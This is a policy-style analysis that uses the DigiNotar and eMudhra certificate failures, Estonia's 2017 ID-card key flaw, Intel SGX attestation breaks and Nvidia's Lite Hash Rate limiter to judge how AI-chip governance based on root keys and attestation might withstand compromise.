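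Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates but did not claim the list was complete. The intruder had administrator rights on the issuing servers, which also held the logs, and the logs showed signs of tampering. The software may also have been able to produce forgeries with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine certificates. DigiNotar therefore couldn't show which of its certificates were genuine, and the only safe course was to reject them all. A chipmaker with an intruder in its signing system would be in the same position unless it kept records that the intruder couldn't reach.

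### Who bore the loss

DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, at first claimed that the breach would have little material impact on DigiNotar's business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011) reports that DigiNotar still insisted on 30 August that its government certificates were safe. Within days, Fox-IT found that the intruder had also compromised the server that issued those certificates. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and a director acting for the state took charge of the company's operations. Most browser makers that still accepted DigiNotar's certificates then stopped accepting them. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

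The government switched to certificates from other authorities, and DigiNotar's last government certificates became invalid on 28 September. The tax administration kept some of its DigiNotar certificates after the general revocation on 1 November, adding other safeguards and accepting what Fox-IT called minimal remaining risks. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* later examined how the government protected its digital communication with citizens and called for strong improvement.

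The Iranian users had probably never heard of DigiNotar, and replacing its certificates did nothing to recover what the attacker had already read.

Many people questioned the whole web certificate system. Fox-IT wrote that the attack had eroded public trust in it, and SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, a legal commentary, asked whether it should "go by the board" and give way to something like licensing, but noted that there was no alternative. The failure of one key holder would have become a failure of the whole system only if browsers could no longer trust certificates from any authority, or if websites and their visitors had given up on certificates. Neither happened, and by 2025 authorities were issuing tens of millions of website certificates a day, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025).

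### Public logs

Google responded to DigiNotar and similar cases with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. *SoK: Delegation and Revocation* (2019), a survey of web certificates, describes the procedure. An authority submits a certificate to a log, and the log server returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time. The website then presents the timestamp along with the certificate.

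The logs are append-only, meaning nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. The server computes a hash of each certificate, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single hash at the top. In this structure, called a Merkle tree, changing any entry changes the top hash. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the server needs only one hash for each level of the tree, about 30 for a log of a billion certificates. A second proof shows that today's log contains every entry from yesterday's.

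Someone with a stolen signing key must therefore either log the forged certificate, where the owner of the web address can see it, or leave it unlogged, in which case browsers will reject it. *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023) adds that browsers require timestamps from more than one log, so that a dishonest authority can't succeed by colluding with a single log operator. The logs don't block forged certificates, and only browser makers can act on what the logs reveal, by removing an authority from their trusted lists.

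Chrome has required timestamps for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, nearly seven years after the DigiNotar breach, so this reform cannot explain why web certificates survived in the years between.

Logs also help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare without its permission, apparently for internal tests. Cloudflare found no sign of abuse, but admitted in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it should have noticed sooner.

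### Removals since 2024

Browser makers now drop authorities for poor conduct as well as for break-ins. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, whose customers included MoneyGram and the accounting firm EY. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year* (2024). Websites had four months to find another supplier, and Entrust later sold its certificate business to its competitor Sectigo. In 2025 Google took the same step against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025) notes that certificates the two had issued before the cut-off date stayed valid.

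The closest later parallel to DigiNotar is eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that the private keys of eight of its intermediate certificates were all smaller than 256, and one was 4. They should have been random numbers more than 100 digits long. Anyone could have computed them from the public certificates in under a second, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Mozilla later removed the root that had signed them, and about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. On 22 October eMudhra's board decided to leave the global market for website certificates, according to The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate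 Authorities*.

Public logs helped here. Chrome's staff found no certificates from the eight weak keys in the logs, and browsers would have refused any unlogged ones, as the Czech site Root.cz explains in *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují*. Detection went much worse, because the keys had been in public view for almost 18 months and had passed two rounds of audits, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

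Neither company survived in the business, and both companies' customers moved to competitors. The response had become faster by the time of the eMudhra case. Browser users were exposed to DigiNotar's forgery for weeks after the company knew of the break-in, whereas the first browsers blocked eMudhra's keys within hours of the report.

Google is now preparing for a problem that would affect several authorities at once. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting any authority's key of a common type called P-256. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, counts 340 affected certificates at eight authorities and estimates that about 23% of all unexpired website certificates depend on them. Google's authority issued roughly two-thirds of that share. The announcement followed an official American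 warning about advances in code-breaking, but nobody has said publicly which advance prompted it.

If the mathematics behind P-256 failed, every key of that type would be unsafe, however carefully its owner had guarded it. The web could still replace those keys in little more than three months. Nearly all the affected certificates would expire before the replacement deadline, and most website owners would get new ones at their next renewal without noticing.

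### Would a chip's root key survive in the same way?

The Dutch government could replace DigiNotar because other authorities sold the same product. Browser makers could also drop DigiNotar and eMudhra without disturbing most of the web. No other company could replace Nvidia in this way, because only Nvidia can sign firmware for its processors. A verifier that stopped trusting Nvidia's root key would no longer be able to monitor many of the chips it was responsible for.

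A designer could fix the public keys of several independent organisations in the silicon. But if the chip accepted any one valid signature, as the web does, a thief would have more places to steal a working key. Requiring joint signatures, as Petrie suggests, is safer. If a chip requires signatures from three of five organisations, a thief with one key can do nothing with it alone, and the other four organisations can still sign. But unless the chip has a fuse to retire the stolen key, that key still counts, and the thief needs only two more.

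Trust lists that software can change were just as important, and this part of the analogy holds for one half of chip governance. In attestation, a verifier checks a chip's certificate as a browser checks a website's, so verifiers could respond to a stolen certificate-signing key much as browsers responded to eMudhra's. A public log of chip certificates could also help verifiers notice a forged one. These measures would not repair a chip whose firmware root key was stolen, because the verifier could no longer be sure which firmware had produced the attestation report.

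Firmware and operating licences are different, because the chip itself does the checking. They are more like the software outside browsers that kept trusting eMudhra. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* reports that curl, a download tool built into Apple's computers, still accepted the bad certificates after Apple had blocked them elsewhere. Apple later fixed this with an update, but an update can't fix a root key in silicon. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that the cryptography in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update during a device's lifetime, and that poor choices at purchase could force costly hardware replacement.

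If all the chips in a generation share one root key, the whole generation fails when the key holder does. The next generation can have a new key, much as the Dutch government switched to a new certificate authority. But the government could buy replacement certificates within weeks, while new chips take years to design and install.

The web's last advantage was that people needed certificates. Banks, shops and governments still needed secure connections the day after DigiNotar collapsed, and their customers wanted browsers to check certificates. This need probably explains more of the system's survival than the number of authorities does, since it also explains why the system survived in the years before public logs. AI chips may be as hard to replace as web certificates, but they would compute just as well without a location check, and governments have so far managed their export controls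 without one. A legislature that lost faith in the check could drop it with little disruption to anyone but its own inspectors.

Attestation is a partial exception, because Nvidia's cloud customers have their own use for it and would press for a repair whatever happened to the governance rules. A location check built on the same keys would benefit from that repair. But no buyer has asked for an operating licence, so governments would have to pay to replace it.

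## Estonia's identity cards: a state programme kept public trust after a chip flaw

In August 2017 researchers warned the Estonian government that the chips in about 750,000 national identity cards had generated weak keys. With enough computing power, someone could calculate a card's private key from its public key and sign documents as its owner. Estonians use the card to log in to banks and government services, sign contracts and vote online. The government announced the flaw in early September, let people vote with the cards in October, and suspended them in November until their holders renewed the keys. The card programme survived, partly because cardholders had few alternatives, whereas DigiNotar's customers could go to another certificate authority after it failed. This makes it harder to tell whether Estonians still trusted the programme.

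### The flaw

Each card has one key pair for logging in and another for signing. The cards used RSA, a type of cryptography in which the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key, but finding them is impractical if the chip chose them at random. A software library from the chipmaker Infineon built the primes by a formula, probably to save time, which left far fewer possible primes. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the pattern from keys the chips had produced, without seeing the library's code. They could then find a private key from its public key alone. Devices containing the library had passed American and international security certification.

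The attack was expensive and slow. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a key of the length used in the cards would cost at most $40,305 on rented computers, and half that on average. At the average cost, breaking one key from every affected card would have cost about $15 billion. An average key would have taken a single processor core about 70 years to break, so an attacker who wanted to break 1,000 voters' keys within a month would have needed more than 800,000 cores.

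Estonian officials therefore had good reason to call large-scale vote fraud "not conceivable", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017). But a foreign intelligence service could easily have afforded $20,000 to impersonate one minister.

Official counts of the affected cards differ slightly. An early announcement, quoted in the cryptographer Schneier's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, gave almost 750,000. Schneier guesses that the problem was worse than politicians admitted. In December the state's Information System Authority (RIA) put the number of affected cards at around 800,000, in a country of 1.3 million people (*Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017).

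### From the warning to the repair

The researchers told RIA about the flaw on 30 August, but the state could have known sooner. Austria had cancelled certificates because of the same fault and written to Estonia about it. RIA looked at the notice and decided it did not concern the Estonian card, according to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*. A representative of Gemalto, the Dutch company that made the cards, claimed to have warned Estonia in June. Estonian agencies replied that the information had been very vague.

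After announcing the flaw, the authorities closed the online directory of public keys so that attackers could no longer look up a victim's key there. By then Nemec and colleagues had analysed the directory keys of about a tenth of citizens, and others could have collected them too. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian consultancy, reported that the State Election Committee kept internet voting for the October local elections. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas promised a repair and backed the card, although his party had long opposed internet voting.

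The researchers published a summary of their findings in mid-October. The police board, which issues the cards, still saw no reason to suspend them and planned to start renewals in November, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. Within three weeks the government had changed its mind. Ratas said he knew of no stolen identities but that the threat had "become real", according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. At midnight on 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Holders could not use these cards to log in to banks or other online services until they renewed the certificates, according to LHV's customer notice, *Important information for ID-card users* (2017).

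The repair was possible because the chip also contained software for another type of key, based on elliptic curves. On 25 October, RIA released an update that switched cards to these keys and replaced their certificates. Holders could update their cards at home with a card reader or at a police service point. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says that Estonia would have suffered much more if the chip had not contained several cryptographic libraries.

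The state had also carried out two earlier rounds of remote renewal, one in the first half of 2017, according to a University of Tartu course page. Estonia suspended the old certificates, whereas other countries revoked theirs, so people could keep the same card if they renewed by 31 March 2018.

Technical problems with the renewal began as soon as the main round opened on 31 October. People who rarely used their cards online crowded into police service points and delayed doctors, notaries and others who needed theirs for work. Some public bodies' software could not accept the new keys.

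By 8 December, 327,000 people had renewed, about 43% of those with suspended cards. People who worked on the repair estimated that almost 100,000 of the affected holders had never used an online service, so those who didn't renew had not necessarily lost faith in the card.

Documents people had already signed remained valid. Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, explains in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that every legally binding signature has a time stamp, which can prove that the owner signed before the flaw became known.

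### Voting and card use after 2017

Internet voting is the best available measure of trust in the card, because anyone who distrusted it could vote on paper. People who needed to file a tax return or bank online had much less choice about using the card.

In October 2017, about a month after the government announced the flaw, more people voted online than in any earlier Estonian election. But the flaw did not affect some of these voters, who had older cards or used mobile-ID, a digital identity on a phone. The election also came before the suspension, so the turnout does not show how people reacted to being locked out.

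The March 2019 parliamentary election is a better test. Voters cast 247,232 of 561,131 votes online, or 44%, according to IDC Online's *I-voting triunfa en Estonia* (2019). The State Electoral Office had earlier described the usual share as about a third. The online share was 46.9% in the 2021 local elections and more than half in the 2023 parliamentary election. In the first five days of voting in the 2025 local elections, 192,270 people voted online and 120,303 at polling stations, according to Baltic News' *31.1 percent of ballots cast after 5 days of advance voting* (2025). Those numbers overstate the final online share, because online voting closed before the main polling day.

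The increase may have other causes. The pandemic gave people a reason to avoid polling stations in 2021, and a former election official calls internet voting "very sticky" in e-Governance Academy's *Internet voting is a very sticky method of participating in elections*. Voters may keep voting online out of habit, without thinking about the card's security. Still, if the flaw had badly damaged trust, many of them would presumably have gone back to paper ballots.

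Officials and contractors who had managed the crisis said in interviews in early 2018 that trust in the card and the state remained high, though one thought people had become less confident in technology generally. They were partly judging their own work, so the voting figures are stronger evidence.

Mobile-ID gained 26,000 users during the crisis, reaching 160,000, and later grew to 251,000, according to Biometric Update's *Estonia signs SK ID as mobile digital ID provider*. This growth is harder to interpret, because some new users may have distrusted the card and others may just have wanted a backup. Either way, they still relied on a state-backed digital identity.

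Internet voting remained a political issue. In September 2024 a vice-president of parliament asked ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to review the law, which led to ODIHR's *Opinion on the Estonian Legislation Regulating Internet Voting*. RIA's *I-voting* (2025) reports that nearly 10% of online voters used an app to check their votes in the 2024 European election and presents this as a good sign, but it could equally mean that some of them had doubts.

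### The supplier and the next cards

Estonia changed manufacturers after the crisis, but not because of it. The police board had signed a contract with the French company Oberthur, now Idemia, in April 2017, before the state understood that its cards had a flaw. ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender* reports that the five-year contract was worth about €40 million. Idemia took over when Gemalto's contract ended in 2018, so the state kept paying for the same general kind of card.

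The police board and Gemalto also argued about compensation. In the summer of 2018, Postimees' *Cyber lollygagging cost the state millions* predicted a settlement of about €1 million, far less than the board had once considered demanding. The board then ended the talks because it did not trust Gemalto, as ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise* reports, and went to court.

The board's largest claim against Gemalto, for €152 million, was over a separate fault. Gemalto had generated some keys outside the chips, where someone could have copied them, according to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*. The board claimed only about €300,000 for Gemalto's failure to report the 2017 flaw. Gemalto denied breaking the contract and later sued the board.

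The French company Thales bought the supplier, Gemalto, in 2019. Despite the quarrel, Thales has since developed a new generation of Estonian cards, which it describes in *Estonia Raises the Bar for Secure Digital Identity in Europe*. The agreement runs for eight years. Officials say they can upgrade the technology without replacing the cards, according to Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*.

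The state also changed how it managed digital identity. RIA's policy paper *Identiteedihalduse ja eID valge raamat 2024* (2024) says that the crisis showed the need for a separate strategy, and that the first was ready by the end of 2018. Judged by funding for the programme's next generation, the flaw did not discredit the programme.

### Why the programme survived

The early announcement probably helped. People heard about the problem from their own government, which also promised to fix it, whereas DigiNotar's failure became public through a user in Iran. The government could not have kept the secret for long, because the researchers were going to publish. But the programme had also survived a similar problem in 2011, which Estonia dealt with without telling the public, so disclosure was not essential to its survival.

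The repair mattered more than the early warning. If the state had needed to replace 750,000 cards by hand, people might have been without a working card for months, and the state would have received much less credit for warning them early.

Nobody has publicly reported that anyone used the flaw against a cardholder. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because a signature made with a stolen key looks genuine. But without a known victim, the government could describe the danger as theoretical for two months. Some people who handled the crisis feared that a single broken card would discredit the whole system.

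Later events give some reason to doubt that. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, describes a separate manufacturing fault that in one case led to the full recovery of a private key, and the programme continued. But a key recovered during research would alarm people much less than a forged vote or an emptied bank account, so the Estonian case cannot show how the public would have reacted to real abuse.

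The programme probably lasted mainly because the card was useful. Close to 5,000 public and private services accepted it, and RIA says that for most of them, paper signatures and in-person visits were no longer an acceptable alternative. People therefore had a reason to renew the card even if they thought it was unsafe. Mobile-ID was a limited substitute, because people with suspended cards had to visit a police service point to activate Mobile-ID.

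The digital rights network EDRi was more critical. It argued that Estonia had done other European countries a service by showing them, to its own detriment, the security problems of putting sensitive government services online.

### Replaceable keys and permanent ones

The weak keys in Estonia correspond to the attestation keys of individual AI chips. Breaking one card's key did not reveal any other card's key, so an attacker had to repeat the work for each card. The key that signed the cards' certificates was still secure, so the state could use it to certify the replacements.

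Infineon's library caused more lasting trouble in laptops. Many laptops contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores keys and can attest to the software on the machine. Nemec and colleagues tested 41 laptop models and found that about 24% had modules that generated weak keys. The manufacturer embeds one key in each module to prove that the module is genuine. An attacker who calculated this key could make a remote computer trust a key created outside the module. The owner could not change the embedded key, and replacing the module alone was nearly impossible, so the remedy was to replace the whole laptop.

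An AI chip with a permanent attestation key would have the same problem as the laptop. To make a repair like Estonia's possible, its designers would have to let the chip generate new keys and include a second type of cryptography in case the first failed. The manufacturer would also need a way to recognise a genuine chip without relying on the weak key, or an impostor could request a new certificate too. These measures would not fix a chip if someone had stolen its firmware root key.

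Estonia also shows why continued sales of governed chips would be poor evidence of trust after a compromise. Buyers might keep ordering them because no rival processor was fast enough, just as some Estonian cardholders renewed to access their bank accounts. Sales would be better evidence if buyers could get an equally good processor without the controls, just as Estonian voters could always use a paper ballot.

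## Intel SGX and Nvidia's mining limiter: what chipmakers did after their protections failed

A chipmaker can stop selling a feature that has failed, so what it builds next is a fair test of whether the failure discredited the idea. Intel's SGX keeps a program's data secret even from whoever runs the computer. Researchers extracted its attestation keys in 2018, and Intel still extended the same kind of protection to whole virtual servers before researchers extracted SGX keys again in 2025. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter slowed cryptocurrency mining on graphics cards. Miners found ways around it, and Nvidia dropped it after less than 20 months. Customers wanted SGX, but the limiter worked against some of the people who bought the cards. That probably explains more of the difference between the companies' responses than how badly each protection failed.

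### One stolen key, millions of suspects

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) lets a program put its code and data in a region of memory, called an enclave, that the rest of the machine can't read or change, even if an attacker controls the operating system. A hospital could use it to process patient records on a rented server without trusting the company that runs the server. Attestation lets the hospital check remotely that its program is in an enclave on a genuine Intel processor.

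In 2018 two research teams independently found a way to read data inside SGX enclaves. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes how they extracted a machine's private attestation key and used it to forge attestation reports. A remote party accepted these as proof that a program was running in an enclave, when it was running outside one under the researchers' control. The teams told Intel in January, and the public learned of the flaw on 14 August.

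A stolen key would normally compromise only the chip it came from, but with SGX the damage spread further because Intel had designed SGX's reports to protect privacy. A verifier could tell that a genuine Intel processor had signed a report but not which one, so it couldn't reject only the compromised machine's reports. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of them. According to the abstract of *Foreshadow*, the extracted keys affected millions of devices.

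A location check on AI chips can't offer this anonymity, because the verifier has to identify each chip. It could therefore reject a single chip whose key was known to have leaked. Such a leak may be hard to detect, though, since the researchers thought an attack like theirs was unlikely to leave traces in ordinary logs.

### New keys, and a move to servers

Intel had distributed corrections to the processors' microcode, their lowest-level instructions, earlier in the year. Operating system updates followed on the day of the announcement, according to eWEEK (2018). The updates could not protect keys that had already been copied, so SGX users also needed new keys. Anjuna, which sells software for SGX, explained how its customers could replace theirs. The microcode update raised a version number inside the processor, and a processor without the update could not get the new keys. A customer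 who accepted only the new keys would therefore shut out every machine that had not been updated.

This puts pressure on owners who avoid updates, but only if they need the proof. A cloud company needs it because its customers ask for it, but a smuggler may not.

Anjuna also argued that the flaw had strengthened the case for SGX, because customers could use attestation to find out whether a server had been repaired. The company had a product to sell, but its argument is sound within limits.

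Intel later left SGX out of its new consumer processors but kept it in its Xeon server processors. It also introduced Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine (the simulated computer a cloud customer rents), so customers don't have to rewrite their programs to run inside an enclave.

The security record may have played a part in Intel's withdrawal of SGX from consumer processors, but demand was also in the cloud. SGX is meant to protect data even from a machine's owner, and people seldom need that on their own laptops. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift in this kind of technology from personal computers to servers, during which the memory that Intel could protect grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel would hardly have expanded the technology so much if it had considered it discredited.

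In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted two SGX root keys from an Intel chip. These keys were secrets belonging to the processor, distinct from the manufacturer's signing key, and one of them underlies the chip's attestation. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* argued that little would follow, because the extracted keys were themselves encrypted and the flaw affected only old processors that Intel no longer supported. Mithril is a vendor in this field and had reason to be reassuring, but if it was right, the damage was limited to those processors.

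### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that required physical access to a server. Battering RAM needed less than $50 of equipment and WireTap about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and both worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, worked on current servers for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

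Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had every update installed and the highest trust rating. Attestation for SGX and TDX depends on the same Intel component, so moving from SGX to TDX would not have helped a customer. With a key from one machine, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report.

They then attacked Nvidia's confidential computing, the feature meant to protect a customer's work on an AI processor and attest that the protection is in place. They presented an apparently genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running AI workloads with no protection. The attestation keys they had extracted were Intel's, not Nvidia's.

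Borrowing an attestation this way probably wouldn't defeat a location check, which needs a prompt answer from one particular chip. It is a bigger threat to rules about what a chip may run, because a verifier could receive an accurate report about an approved processor while the forbidden work ran on the one next to it.

### Outside the threat model

Intel did not dispute the results but held that they were not a failure of the product. In a 2021 paper, it had excluded attackers with this kind of physical access from its threat model, the list of attackers that a designer undertakes to stop. It therefore did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. After the third attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position and noted that the research covered its newest server processors, the Xeon 6 line. SC Media reported that neither Intel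 nor AMD, whose equivalent feature was also affected, planned to issue mitigations.

Intel had limited its responsibility in a similar way before. *SGAxe*, a paper on how SGX fails in practice, quotes Intel's view that preventing side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing, "is a matter for the enclave developer".

Intel recommends an optional mode on its newer Xeons that makes attacks like Battering RAM harder. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix existing processors against attacks like TEE.fail with an update, because the weakness is in the hardware that encrypts memory. Future hardware could be better protected, and WireTap suggests several design changes, according to SecurityWeek.

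The weakness resulted partly from a choice Intel made. Chuang and colleagues call the newer memory encryption a step back from the version of SGX on personal computers, and say Intel wanted to protect far more memory. The newer encryption made the later product weaker than the original against an attacker with physical access to the machine. Cloud customers had asked for room to run large programs, and they were renting from companies that keep strangers out of their buildings.

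Intel's position is reasonable for those customers. It advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how the machine behind it is physically protected, and a large cloud company can provide guards and locked cages and has a reputation to lose. But with a smuggled AI chip, the person the verifier distrusts controls the building and its guards, and he has years to try attacks on a machine he can risk damaging.

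Some blockchain services already depend on machines in strangers' hands, so they are a better guide to governed AI chips than the cloud is, and they fared badly. They let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation, which was supposed to remove the need to trust the operator. One of them, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month for users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator there could trade ahead of other users for profit, undetected.

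According to Chuang and colleagues, many such services now check that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre before they trust its attestation, and several are working on lists of individual processors known to be in safe places. This is awkward for chip governance, because proposals for AI chips would use attestation to prove location, whereas these services need to know the location before they can believe the attestation. An owner who can extract an AI chip's key could leave the key in Malaysia and take the chip to Shenzhen. Someone independent would have to visit the chip, or seal it in a tamper-evident case, before its signatures could be strong evidence of its location. Attestation might then make such visits rarer, but it would be rash to replace them with it.

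Seven years of broken protections did not stop companies from funding and launching the next generation of products. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists the launches alongside the attacks. Nvidia's H100 shipped with confidential computing in 2023, the same year researchers published attacks on both Intel's and AMD's protections. In 2024 the three largest cloud companies promoted the technology for AI, while researchers published two attacks on Intel's TDX. In May 2025 Google announced confidential clusters of H100s. These launches are not evidence of sales, and they all came before the attacks of autumn 2025, so they don't show how customers reacted to the news that Nvidia's attestation had been fooled.

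### A limiter that "cannot be hacked"

In early 2021 gamers could hardly find a graphics card to buy, partly because people were using the cards to mine Ethereum. Ethereum then rewarded miners for computing huge numbers of hashes, a repetitive calculation that Nvidia's gaming cards did well. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced a limiter for the new RTX 3060. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half.

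Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards with no display outputs, but miners had good reason to prefer the gaming cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists the best of the mining cards at 86 million hashes a second on 320 watts, against 98 million on 224 watts for the RTX 3080, a gaming card that then had no limiter. The RTX 3080 therefore computed about 60% more hashes for the same electricity.

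Nvidia first told the press that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It then narrowed the claim to say that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver, because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware performed a secure handshake. A governance function in firmware would rely on much the same arrangement.

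Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia itself sent developers and testers a driver containing internal code that removed the mining limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) pointed out that this was too late because too many people had copies. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. The driver had no expiry date, so a miner could use it indefinitely and earn about $5 a day in profit from each card.

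Smith was somewhat consoled that the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and that a few of the other checks for mining still worked.

Nobody stole a key, so this was an enforcement bypass. But for one file, the effect was the same as if an outsider had used Nvidia's signing key, because the card could not distinguish a mistaken signature from an intended one. Guarding the private key does not reduce this risk. An AI chip would need either a way to refuse a driver its maker had withdrawn or a licence that expires.

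Nvidia kept using the limiter despite this embarrassment. In May 2021 it extended the limiter to newly made versions of three faster cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate" so that buyers would know what they were getting (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). Cards that people already owned kept their full mining speed. In August the mining company NiceHash restored limited cards to 70% of full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia shipped a revised limiter in two new cards in 2022.

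### The theft of 2022

On 23 February 2022 Nvidia discovered an intrusion into its network. The company told Fox Business that the intruder had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information (*Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*). A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and made the limiter central to its demands. In a message that Sophos reproduced, the alleged hackers said they wanted to help miners and gamers, and threatened to publish a large folder of hardware files unless Nvidia removed the limiter from the whole 30 series.

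The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes Lapsus$ as a loosely organised group that included several juveniles. If well-funded companies couldn't keep out teenagers, the board asked, how could they expect to withstand a state? Anyone planning to have a chipmaker hold the root key for an arms agreement should probably ask the same question.

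The leaked material included two certificates Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* reports that criminals were using them to sign malware a day later. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows accepts expired certificates for drivers. Tyson's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* notes that blocking them might also have stopped some of Nvidia's older, legitimate drivers.

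Nvidia has already lost some signing keys. Those keys made software look like Nvidia's to Windows. They were separate from the signature check on the card, and losing them was much less serious than losing a root key would be. But a certificate that had expired more than seven years earlier was still useful to a thief, because Microsoft, not Nvidia, decided whether Windows would accept it.

Nvidia did not remove the limiter when the thieves demanded it. They had also threatened to publish their own bypass, but police seem to have arrested members of the group before they could, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. In May 2022, NiceHash independently released software that bypassed the limiter, running an RTX 3080 Ti at 117 million hashes a second, up from between 85 and 88 million. A little later, NiceHash brought the two cards with the revised limiter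 to 90% of their full mining speed, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported.

### Why Nvidia dropped it

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the mining limiter. PC Gamer tested the driver by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that uses a nearly identical method, and an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes a second (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

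The release notes didn't mention the change, so outsiders had to guess the reason. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) attributed it to a last attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer argued, more convincingly, that this made little sense because there were few miners left to sell to. It estimated that a card would have needed about 600 million hashes a second at 300 watts to come close to breaking even, nearly six times what the unlocked card could do.

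The end of Ethereum mining explains the timing well. Nvidia could have dropped the limiter in May, after the full bypass, but it waited five months. It had also kept revising the limiter after earlier failures, which suggests that it might have tried again if mining had stayed profitable. The bypass probably contributed to the decision too, since by the autumn the limiter was stopping hardly anyone and Nvidia had little to lose by removing it. The card shortage was also easing. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* noted that card prices had been falling since at least the beginning of the year. All of this happened within a few months, so the limiter is poor evidence that chipmakers abandon restrictions because they have been broken.

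Nvidia's limiter is better evidence that an imperfect restriction can still be useful. For about a year, most miners with a limited card had to accept a lower speed or the inconvenience of mining two currencies at once. Some who looked for a way around the limiter downloaded malware that posed as an unlock. An export control that kept smugglers from fully using each new chip for a year would achieve much of its purpose. However, no one has shown that Nvidia's limiter put more cards in gamers' hands.

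### Protection that buyers want, and restrictions they resist

SGX's customers wanted it repaired because its failure put them at risk. But people who had bought Nvidia cards for mining benefited when the limiter failed, and a company that served miners turned the bypass into a product.

This also affected who looked for flaws and what they did with them. The academics who broke SGX in 2018 gave Intel seven months' notice, which it used to prepare the updates. A miner who found a flaw in the limiter had no reason to warn Nvidia. A smuggler who extracted the key from an AI chip would have strong reason to keep it secret, and the chipmaker might learn of it only when the chip was found somewhere it wasn't allowed.

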